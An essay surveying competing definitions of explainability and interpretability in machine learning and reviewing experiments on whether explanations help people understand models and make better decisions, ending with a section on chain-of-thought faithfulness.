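In practice, the satisfaction requirement might reward explanations that are satisfying but false. Such explanations fail the requirements of accuracy and truthfulness, but Besold and Uckelman set no threshold for truth, whereas a bank can measure satisfaction with a one-line questionnaire. A developer who wants to improve a score will therefore find satisfaction easier to raise than truthfulness.

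Requiring satisfaction also creates a less obvious problem. Suppose an applicant who suspects discrimination receives a correct and clear account of the formula but remains unconvinced. By this standard, the bank has not explained the refusal, even though the applicant now understands it and knows how to get the loan next time. Another applicant may be satisfied with "payment history" and never check whether the bank's records are right. It would be better to report satisfaction alongside an explanation than to make it part of the definition.

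Besold and Uckelman also hold that "no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else", because what a person knows and wants to know is private. Taken literally, this would be as much a problem for teachers as for machines, yet teachers manage by asking questions. A bank could ask an applicant what would happen with an income of 64 thousand, and the answer would be good evidence of whether the letter had worked as an explanation. Only the feeling of satisfaction is private in a stronger sense, and people can report that too.

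For automated systems, they draw a more modest conclusion, that no single answer can be guaranteed to explain a decision to everybody. This favours an engine that takes follow-up questions, as MYCIN did with its WHY command, over one that sends every applicant the same deduction. In 2017, Besold and his co-authors considered it dangerous that people with different backgrounds arrive at different explanations, but a year later he and Uckelman expected such people to need different ones. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in false explanations. The applicant may need to hear about income and an auditor about weights, but both accounts have to be true of the same network.

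## How do other definitions of the terms compare?

Doran, Schulz and Besold divided systems into four kinds. In the same year, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave a single broad definition of interpretability, adapted from a dictionary: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The bank could meet this definition by publishing its four-parameter loan formula, or by keeping its neural network and adding a phrase about payment history to each refusal. The definition doesn't specify which human has to understand, how well, or whether the presentation has to be accurate.

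Doshi-Velez and Kim are more specific about when people need interpretability. They trace the need to incompleteness, meaning that designers cannot fully write down what they want. A bank can train a model to match its repayment records, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, so somebody has to judge the model's reasons. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, because engineers who are unsure where a missile is can still calculate how unsure they are. They think programs that sort letters by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions need no explanation, because errors do little harm or because people have studied the problem and tested the system well enough to trust it.

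They also complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of test. Researchers can give experts the real task, such as diagnosing patients with the model's help. They can give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. Or they can test without people by measuring a proxy for interpretability, such as how few inputs the model uses, preferably after experiments with people have validated that kind of model. The choice of test settles much of what the definition leaves open, including who must understand the model and for what task. If a loan officer can predict the bank's decisions from the formula, it is interpretable to that officer for that task, but an applicant may still not understand it.

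### Must the model itself be simple?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed much narrower definitions, which Broniatowski (2021) quotes in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For Rudin, an interpretable model has a form constrained to be useful to someone or to respect what people know about the subject. For example, a bank might require that an extra missed payment never improve an applicant's score. An explainable model is a black box with a second model created afterwards to explain it. Doran, Schulz and Besold hoped that researchers would build truly explainable systems, whereas Rudin wants people to avoid explainable models, in her sense, when the stakes are high.

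She argues that the second model can hide how the first one works and mislead the people who rely on it. Even if the second model is accurate for cases close to the applicant's, it doesn't show how far that accuracy extends or whether it drops gradually or suddenly. Suppose the bank's network behaves like the formula up to an income of 55 thousand, but adds nothing to the score for income above that. An analyst fits a simple model to incomes near the applicant's 40 thousand, correctly finds that each extra thousand adds 0.05 to the score, and tells the applicant that 64 thousand would be enough. If the applicant reaches that income and nothing else changes, the score will be −0.45, and the bank will refuse the loan again.

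Broniatowski gives a much more serious example of relying on a model outside its range. NASA engineers concluded that the foam that hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing posed no threat, and the shuttle was lost on re-entry. Rudin recommends using a simpler model in the first place and points out that simpler models are sometimes just as accurate.

Broniatowski replies that her objection matters more to a data scientist, who wants to know how a model works, than to someone who has to act on its output. Readers also need some knowledge to interpret a simple model. One transparent model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with lower risk, the same misleading pattern that Lipton described, but only a reader who knew some medicine would notice the problem. The constraints that keep a model simple may also be mistaken. It is often reasonable to assume that a larger dose has a larger effect,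 but a model of waves that could only rise would be wrong because waves also fall.

This reply shows that a simple form does not guarantee understanding, but it does not address Rudin's complaint that the second model may be false. That problem matters less when someone can check the explanation. In a well-known example, the method LIME showed developers that a network had mistaken a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Developers can test such an explanation on new pictures and discard it if it is wrong. The refused applicant cannot test the explanation they are given, so Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like the bank's.

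Her definition of an interpretable model is harder to defend than her argument. A large network that satisfied the rule about missed payments would seem to meet it, even though nobody could follow the network's calculations.

### Is a complete explanation still an explanation if nobody can follow it?

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough, and in familiar enough words, for a particular person to understand. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Revealing every parameter and operation in a neural network gives a perfectly complete explanation of it.

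The two standards become harder to meet together as models grow. ResNet, a popular image-classification network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on each picture, so its complete explanation is useless to a human reader. A short description is easier to read but is often little help in predicting the network's behavior. Tools that translate a network into something simpler face the same problem. For example, DeepRED produces decision trees that stay close to the original network but can be very large.

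The conflict is not inevitable. The loan formula's four numbers give a complete explanation that many people can read. The bank could still shorten it to "we refuse people with two missed payments", which would be easier to understand but wrong about the neighbour who has two missed payments, earns 70 thousand and gets the loan.

Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to win the trust of people who cannot understand its limitations. They also repeat a warning that researchers who rely on people's ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, because people prefer simple descriptions. They therefore want systems to offer explanations at several levels of detail, and researchers to judge a method at all of them. For example, a loan applicant could start with a sentence about missed payments and ask for the calculation if the sentence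 seemed wrong.

Gilpin and colleagues require an explainable model to have both interpretability and completeness, and they expect it to answer relevant questions and be auditable. Every explainable model is therefore interpretable under their definition. Rudin calls a black box explainable when a second model has been added to explain it, so a typical explainable model is not interpretable under her definition.

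Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, also accept that a full list of a network's operations explains its output, and conclude that neural networks are already explainable. They take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and apply each to a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms:

- Deductive-nomological. An explanation deduces an event from laws and observed facts. The network's weights and structure serve as the laws and the numbers in the image as the facts, and together they entail the grade.
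- Inductive-statistical. An explanation shows that an event was probable. Details of the training procedure and the images explain why the network is usually accurate.
- Causal-mechanical. An explanation cites the causal processes and interactions that led to an event. Here these are the operations of each layer and the signals between them.
- New mechanist. An explanation describes how parts and their activities produce a result. The parts are the network's nodes and layers, and their activity is signalling.

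Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. A deduction with a million steps, for example, is still a deduction, though few people could understand it. They therefore reject the common view that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, although the networks may become harder for people to understand. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one.

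This can be done without any loss of accuracy. If the bank puts the applicant's two missed payments and four years in the job into its formula, only income is left as a variable:

z = 0.05 × income − 3.2

The bank can now write, "with your record, we lend to people who earn at least 64 thousand". This is exactly right for the cases it covers. Erasmus and colleagues would call it a local interpretation, because those are only some of the cases that the original formula explains.

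For a network, the analyst usually has to approximate its function f with a simpler function g that gives similar outputs, for example by keeping the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² small across the possible inputs. But g can be close to f overall and still be wrong about one applicant. Erasmus and colleagues also hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world and that a deductive explanation needs true premises. The premise that the bank used g would be false, so an argument that relies on it is strictly not a deductive explanation of what the network did. Their theory is more convincing for interpretations that preserve the truth than for approximations.

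Erasmus and colleagues' standard for "explainable" is also very easy to meet. A bank required to explain its refusals could meet it by sending each applicant the few million weights in its model. Erasmus and colleagues do not recommend this, since they believe people who call for explainability usually want explanations they can understand. Miller would not count the weights as an explanation to the applicant, because he expects the explainer to select causes and convey them to someone.

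### The same words with opposite meanings

Broniatowski distinguishes explanation, which describes the mechanism that led to an output, from interpretation, which gives the output's meaning in context, including the user's goals and values. For example, when a car's check-engine light comes on, an explanation might be that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

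He applies the same distinction to a program that advises doctors on antibiotics and estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. To explain its advice, the program would list the patient's symptoms and the weight of each, and show how they add up to that estimate. To interpret the advice, the program would tell the doctor that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance.

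Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store the exact details of what they see and its gist, or basic meaning, at the same time, and prefer to rely on the gist when making decisions. Experts do this even more than novices. A simple account of what an output means can therefore help people decide even if it reveals little about the mechanism. But the experiments behind this theory cannot show that the gist should be called "interpretation" and the mechanism "explanation", because that is a choice of vocabulary. Broniatowski also describes the data that directly support his distinction as preliminary.

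He also arranges a bank's loan network in five levels, from top to bottom: its purpose of recommending loans, the calculation of a credit score, the neural network that performs it, the computation, and the physical computers. The level below explains how a level works, and the level above explains why it is there, so the same fact can answer a "how" question about one level and a "why" question about another. For example, a customer who asks how the bank recommends loans and an engineer who asks why it runs a neural network can both be told that the system calculates a credit score.

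NIST lists explainability and interpretability as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as accuracy, privacy and fairness. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework distinguishes the two terms as Broniatowski does. Explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose.

The physicists Gambhir and colleagues use the words almost the opposite way from Broniatowski. They tie interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to existing scientific knowledge. In their sense, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if gravity were much stronger, because the equation would have the same form. Astronomers' formulas for how dark matter is spread around a galaxy are interpretable but not fully explainable, because astronomers know how each parameter changes the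 curve but not why the curve has that shape. Broniatowski would call a description of how such a formula produces its output an explanation.

The two accounts would still differ somewhat if the two words were swapped in one of them, because Broniatowski's context includes what the user wants, while the physicists' context is scientific knowledge. The advice to visit a mechanic is an interpretation in Broniatowski's sense, but on its own it is neither an interpretation nor an explanation in the physicists' sense, because it contains no information about how the car's program works. If an engineer traced the irregular fuel flow to a worn part, the program's behaviour would become more explainable in the physicists' sense, but Broniatowski would probably see the finding as a more detailed explanation of the mechanism.

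The 2017 classes do not fully match Broniatowski's definitions either. Doran and colleagues call a system interpretable if users can follow its mathematics, but Broniatowski would call that system explainable. Their comprehensible system, which gives users meaningful symbols, is closer to what he calls interpretable.

### Can a model be explainable without being interpretable?

Gambhir and colleagues claim that, in general, no model is explainable without being interpretable. This seems to conflict with Doran, Schulz and Besold's account of comprehensible systems, whose mechanisms may be hidden. Most of the disagreement is over definitions. Under Gambhir and colleagues' definition, a model that nobody has interpreted cannot be explainable, whatever it outputs, but Doran and colleagues do not require this interpretation for a system to be comprehensible.

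The physicists also use "interpretable" broadly. One of their examples is an opaque network that imitates a slow physics simulation. Scientists can test how it responds to different levels of noise and where it breaks down, and Gambhir and colleagues count this knowledge as partial interpretation. By the same standard, an analyst who submitted invented applications to the bank's network and found that missed payments led to refusals would have partly interpreted it, though Doran and colleagues would still regard the network's mechanism as hidden.

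This broad definition of interpretation makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any success in understanding a model counts as some interpretation of it. For example, Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, among models that are neither interpretable nor explainable, but then describe how biology helps explain its predictions. Its designers built in the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. The physicists reply that anyone who can discuss this must already have interpreted the model's structure. That keeps their claim consistent, but it also means that AlphaFold is partly interpretable, which contradicts its place on the list.

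How much people can learn about a particular network without examining its internals is a factual question that no definition can settle. If the analyst can submit as many invented applications as they like, they can find the income at which this applicant would have been approved, but an applicant who is told only "payment history" cannot tell whether that was the real reason. Gambhir and colleagues conjecture that any model with predictive value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. To test this, researchers would have to agree beforehand on what would count as finding nothing of that kind.

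A driver can act on a check-engine light without knowing how it works, but only because the manufacturer knew what the program should detect. Broniatowski's view that users often need only the meaning of an output is therefore compatible with the physicists' view that somebody first needs some grasp of the model. A neural network may meet neither need, since its developers may not know what it has learned to detect.

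### One term for both

The international standards bodies avoid choosing between these divisions. In a technical specification, ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability by whether a particular audience can understand why an AI system behaves as it does. They acknowledge that some people call this interpretability and give "explainability" another meaning, but they use "explainability" as an umbrella term. They want to help organisations comply with regulations, whichever word a regulation uses.

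ISO/IEC do distinguish an explanation from an interpretation. An explanation is the result of expressing reasons in a way people can understand, and an interpretation is the result of a person understanding them. If the bank writes a clear letter and the applicant understands it, the letter is the explanation and the applicant's understanding of it is the interpretation. An analyst who works out the reasons from the formula also has an interpretation, even though nobody has explained them.

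The reasons can be rationales, which identify causes that affected the system's decision, or justifications, which give information sufficient to choose that decision without assuming that the system used it. The specification therefore accepts a letter that justifies a loan refusal by the applicant's missed payments as an explanation, even if the network refused the loan because of income. It also allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable when it means leaving out details the applicant cannot use. But it is risky when the bank does not say whether its letter gives a rationale or a justification, because the applicant may spend a year repairing a payment record that played no part in the decision.

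The specification is more helpful on "black box", which it splits into two terms. People can see only the outputs of a closed box, while an opaque box lacks an intelligible structure. If the bank keeps its regression secret, the regression is a closed box to applicants but not an opaque one. The network is an opaque box even to engineers who can inspect all its weights. Doran, Schulz and Besold would call both systems opaque to the applicant.

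The table applies the definitions to two loan models. One is a regression that the bank has published. The other is a large neural network that its engineers can inspect, but applicants see only its decision.

| Author and word | Applies to | Requires | Depends on the user? | Loan regression | Loan network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretable | System | It can explain or present in terms a human understands | Yes | Yes, for people who understand the formula | Not until someone adds an understandable explanation |
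| Rudin: interpretable | Model | A constrained form that is useful to someone or respects knowledge of the subject | Partly | Yes | No, unless designers constrain it |
| Rudin: explainable | Black-box model | A second model that explains it | No | Needs no second model | Yes, once an analyst adds one |
| Gilpin and colleagues: interpretable | Explanation or system | A simple description in familiar terms | Yes | Yes, for people who can read the formula | The weights are not; a short summary may be |
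| Gilpin and colleagues: complete | Explanation | An accurate description that helps people anticipate behaviour | Mostly no | The formula is complete | The full list of weights and operations is; a short summary is not |
| Broniatowski: explainable | System and its output | A description of the mechanism behind the output | Its usefulness does | Yes, by working through the formula | Only with difficulty, even for experts |
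| Broniatowski: interpretable | System and its output | Meaning in light of the user's goals and the system's purpose | Yes | If the reader can see what the score means for them | If the bank adds what the decision means for the applicant |
| Gambhir and colleagues: interpretable | Model | A structure that people can understand or approximate | Yes | Very | Barely |
| Gambhir and colleagues: explainable | Model, once interpreted | A link to existing knowledge of the subject | On what is known in the field | If economists can account for the weights | Only as far as someone has interpreted it |
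| Erasmus and colleagues: explainable | Phenomenon, such as an output | An explanation of a recognised scientific kind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Erasmus and colleagues: interpretable | Explanation | Someone can turn it into a more understandable one | Yes | Yes, for example by filling in one applicant's record | Yes, if a local or approximate account helps the reader |
| ISO/IEC: explainable | System | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for its behaviour | Yes | Yes, for people who can follow the formula | Not to applicants until the bank adds reasons |
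| ISO/IEC: intrinsically interpretable | Model | An intelligible decision process in its structure or content | Partly | Yes | No; it is an opaque box |

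## Can comprehensibility be measured?

Many of the definitions above call the bank's regression interpretable or explainable only to people who can follow the formula. An experiment can establish who those people are. The computer scientist Donald Michie had already built a requirement of this kind into his account of machine learning in 1988. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, describe his three criteria:

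- Weak. A system uses sample data to improve its performance on later data.
- Strong. The system must also "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form".
- Ultra-strong. The communication must also be "operationally effective", so that the user understands what the system has learned and what follows from it.

The bank's regression meets the weak criterion if it predicts repayment better as the bank's records grow, and it arguably meets the strong one when the bank prints the formula. A developer can check both without outside help. The third criterion depends on the reader, because the system must communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves what a person can do (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Researchers usually compare that person with someone who has studied only the data. The bank could have one group of loan officers study the formula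 and another study the past records, then ask both to predict which new applicants will repay. If the first group does no better, the formula fails the criterion, even if the person who wrote it finds it clear.

Doran, Schulz and Besold drew on Michie for their idea of a comprehensible system, but their definition includes no such test. Besold helped provide one in separate work.

### Family trees with the names removed

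Schmid, Besold and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they can, after studying it briefly, use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. They modelled this on school reading tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. Because the definition is relative to a group, a program's comprehensibility can differ from one group to another. It measures only how well people can use the program, whether or not they think they understand it.

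The programs in their experiment were short sets of logical rules about families. One of them, in plain notation, was:

p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

Here p means "grandparent" and p1 means "parent". The second is an invented predicate, an auxiliary concept that a learning program introduces to shorten its rules. Without it, defining a grandparent takes four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, and defining a great-grandparent takes eight instead of three.

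The researchers analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog. Each student worked through four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw the meaningless labels q1 and q2. The researchers also varied whether a program used the invented predicate p, and whether students had to suggest a name for p before or after the questions.

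Average scores were higher with familiar words on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The invented predicate did not help in general. It came closest to helping on "great-grandparent", where it shortened the program most, but only among students who had meaningless labels and named the relation afterwards (p = 0.09). Students who named a relation correctly scored much higher than those who named it wrongly. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.75 and 3.08 correct answers out of seven. Finding the name may not have caused the higher scores, because answering the questions may have helped students find the name, and telling students to name the relation first did not improve scores in general.

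Every student could see every rule, and replacing "father" with q1 changes nothing in a program's logic. The difference in scores is some evidence that presentation affects how comprehensible a visible mechanism is. The evidence is modest, since it rests mainly on one program out of four. In a pilot at Imperial College London with 16 more experienced students, 13 answered everything correctly, whichever labels they had. The experiment also departed from the researchers' own definition, because the program appeared again on the page with the first question. It provides little evidence about comprehensible systems in the sense of Doran and colleagues, which may hide their mechanism, because the program students read was the whole mechanism.

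### Rules that people could use but not find

The same five researchers then tested Michie's third criterion directly. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about an imaginary chemistry and asked students to work out which pairs of substances react exothermically. Metagol, a learning program, had found the rules from the same examples the students received.

Of the 43 students, 22 began with the examples alone, and only one of them found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24. Practice might explain part of this improvement, but a separate group of 21 who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

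The gain is large, though the low starting score exaggerates it somewhat. Five of the seven questions were true or false, and the other two had four possible answers each besides "don't know", so a student who guessed every time would average about three correct answers. The starting score of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know". The rules may have made them more confident about answering, as well as helping them answer correctly.

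The result is still good evidence that people can apply rules they could not have discovered. It doesn't show that they knew why the rules held, and because the chemistry was imaginary, the rules had no underlying explanation.

### When a correct explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, allowed for the possibility that reading a machine's rules makes people worse at a task. They measure the effect of an explanation as a difference:

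effect = accuracy after studying examples and the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

An effect is beneficial if positive and harmful if negative. Loosely applied to the chemistry experiment, the measure compares students who saw the rules at once with those who had only examples, and gives an effect of 4.33/7 − 1.76/7, or about 37 percentage points.

Their own task was noughts and crosses. In three preliminary trials, with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, they found no consistent effect. They attributed this to adults already knowing the game and children being overwhelmed by the information. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players occupy nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. These combinations replace the visible lines of noughts and crosses.

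A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. To win in one move, a player takes the cell that completes a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that creates two pairs (two marks in a line whose third cell is empty) and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, and the player wins with the other. The rule for winning in three moves combines several such conditions.

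Ninety online workers took part, and the researchers analysed the results of 58 whose first scores were close to average. Half of these learned from examples marked with the right answers, and the other half also received explanations. The explanations made no difference to play in positions that could be won in one move, but improved it in those that needed two (p = 0.028). In positions that needed three moves, people played worse after reading the explanations, although the rules in the explanations were correct.

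Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be small enough to learn, and using it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, because looking for the winning cell is just as easy. For the first condition, they estimate how many possible sets of rules a learner would have to search through:

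B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p the number of available concepts, j the largest number of conditions in a rule and n the number of rules. In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which gives 32ⁿ possibilities. The researchers put the limit at two rules (1,024 possibilities) for the online workers and four rules (about a million) for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

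The idea resembles Michie's "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the class of programs whose demands on storage and computation suit human understanding. The paper also considers teaching in stages, because a learner who can reuse a concept has fewer possibilities to search.

The numbers seem more precise than the evidence justifies. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from people playing the same game, so the harm they observed fits their theory but does not test it independently. The student experiment cannot confirm the theory either, because the analysis included only nine students, seven with explanations and two without. The evidence of harm therefore comes from one kind of position in one game, but it is enough to refute the assumption that a correct explanation cannot do harm.

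The online workers who had received explanations described their strategy for two-move positions 37 times, and the researchers rated only two of the descriptions as high in quality. The researchers had asked about wrong and hesitant moves first, which must have lowered the number of good descriptions. Even so, people may be able to use an explanation that they could not repeat to anyone else, so a test of performance could give a different result from a test that asks them to explain.

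Researchers have since tried using language models as teachers. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that the models' explanations are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

### Showing people the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger experiments, in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that any difference in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

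"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" treats interpretability as something that can't be measured directly, and measures several kinds of behaviour instead. Suppose a participant guesses that a model will value an apartment at $1.0 million. The model's prediction is $1.2 million, and after seeing it the participant estimates the price at $1.1 million. The apartment sold for $1.3 million. The participant was off by $200,000 in predicting the model's output, differed from the model by $100,000 in the final estimate, and missed the actual price by $200,000.

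| Measure | Calculation | Example | A low value means that the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | Gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it | $0.2 million | can predict the model |
| Deviation | Gap between the model's prediction and the participant's estimate of the price | $0.1 million | follows the model |
| Prediction error | Gap between the actual price and the participant's estimate | $0.2 million | does the task well |

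In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, as Lipton's idea of simulatability would suggest. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden, even though on ordinary apartments people would have done better to adopt the model's predictions than to adjust them.

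The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who were shown the weights, and therefore the cause of the mistake, stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who were not. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

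In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 participants, some of whom were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. This result fits the researchers' explanation of information overload, although they did not measure attention directly, and a warning might help for other reasons, such as making people doubt the model.

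In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at predicting it, worse even than those who saw none. The researchers noticed this only after the fact, but it appeared in both experiments. It is the clearest evidence here that showing people a mechanism is not the same as getting them to comprehend it. Seeing the mechanism did help people predict the two-input model, however, so visibility seems to aid comprehension when there is little to see.

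These results come from one model and one task, with participants who were paid between $1 and $2.50. A professional valuer might have noticed the third bathroom immediately. Participants may also have distrusted a model that used only two of the eight facts they could see, which would explain why they did not follow it more closely.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most people who receive an explanation from an AI system want to make a better decision, and predicting what the system will do is at best a means to that. The measured benefit can depend on whether explained advice is compared with no help or with unexplained advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments making the first comparison, with 4,589 participants, and the second, with 7,706. In an earlier version of the analysis, Haag (2025) found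 that people with explained advice did better at classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. The size of the effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, use a more demanding standard. They re-analysed 74 studies collected by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, and compared people working with an AI system against either the people alone or the system alone, whichever did better. They express the difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If people alone are right 60% of the time, the system alone 80% and the two together 75%, then g is negative, even though the system improved people's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

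When people received explanations but never learned whether their decisions were right, g was −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they also received the correct answers, g was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how much to rely on the system. This is plausible, since an explanation that mentions snow helps little until people have seen how often the system is wrong about snowy pictures.

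The inference is also far from established. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for their estimated effect includes zero. No study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. If the inference is right, though, most experiments have put explanations at a disadvantage, because a typical study in the collection gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

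Studies disagree partly because their participants differ in how much they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts are positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation improved the detection of deception. They could add little to judgments of sentiment, because people had already gathered most of what the explanations contained from the text. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that in a study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Expert dermatologists, by contrast, did no better with explained advice than with advice alone. They gained three percentage points when the researchers instead combined human and AI judgments made separately.

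*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of explanation can affect people's ability to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. With the text alone, participants were right 50.2% of the time. The researchers used a simulator trained on people's actual decisions to improve a language model's explanations, which raised accuracy to 63.8%. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but none brought them above 50% on texts by AI. Simulated readers are a poor substitute for human ones, since a language model in the participants' place reached 76.4% with explanations that the researchers had not yet improved, while people given the same kind of help stayed close to chance.

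The participants benefited without seeing the inside of any model, which gives some support to treating comprehensibility as separate from a visible mechanism. But better decisions do not prove comprehension, because a participant could become more accurate by taking the hint in an explanation without understanding what distinguishes the two kinds of writing. A follow-up test on new texts without explanations, like those of Schmid and Ai, would help to show whether participants had learned the distinction.

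Whether explanations appear to help also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with about 60% accuracy whether they worked alone, with AI advice, or with advice and explanations of its fairness. But their decisions to deny parole were correct significantly more often with the explanations than with AI advice alone (53%) or no help (45%). Differences in accuracy by race and sex also shrank.

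### Feeling that one understands

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) sorts what user studies measure into task performance, knowing when to trust the model, and self-reported understanding and trust. Self-reports are the easiest to collect, but they predict the other two poorly.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) measured performance, agreement with the AI system and confidence separately, before and after people saw an explanation. In one group given rule-based explanations, the average task score was 2.27 before and 2.23 after. Yet among people who believed the system was highly accurate, those given rules ended up the most confident in their decisions. People who believed it was inaccurate agreed with it more after reading what change in the input would have altered its prediction.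 An explanation can evidently make people more willing to accept an answer without improving their performance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap in their first experiment. People who saw the two weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who had the hidden eight-input version, but they did not follow the model any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment, so it may have been due to chance. Confidence in a model is also not quite the same as a feeling of understanding it, since someone may trust a navigation app with no idea how it chooses a route.

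Speed is also an unreliable sign of understanding. In the family-tree experiment, students who took longer tended to score lower (r = −0.38), as expected if they were confused. But *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an earlier study in which more complex explanations slowed people down and seemed less usable to them, with no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions. Those people may have understood the more complex explanations just as well but needed more time to read them.

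## Do a model's own words show how it reached its answer?

An explanation can help people with a task even if it is wrong about the model. This matters more now that language models write their own explanations. Before answering, many produce a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem in steps. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

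In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres will typically write that it needs the third side, get 13 from Pythagoras's theorem and add the three lengths to reach 30. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 do so.

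Under Doran, Schulz and Besold's 2017 account, a chain of thought makes a system comprehensible, because readers can use its words to relate the question to the answer. It also looks like the line of reasoning they wanted a truly explainable system to supply, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank trains a second program on refusal letters written by loan officers, then uses it to explain its neural network's decisions. The program will learn to write convincing letters, but its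 training includes no information about what the network computed. A list of every multiplication the network performed would be entirely faithful, but it would not convince an applicant.

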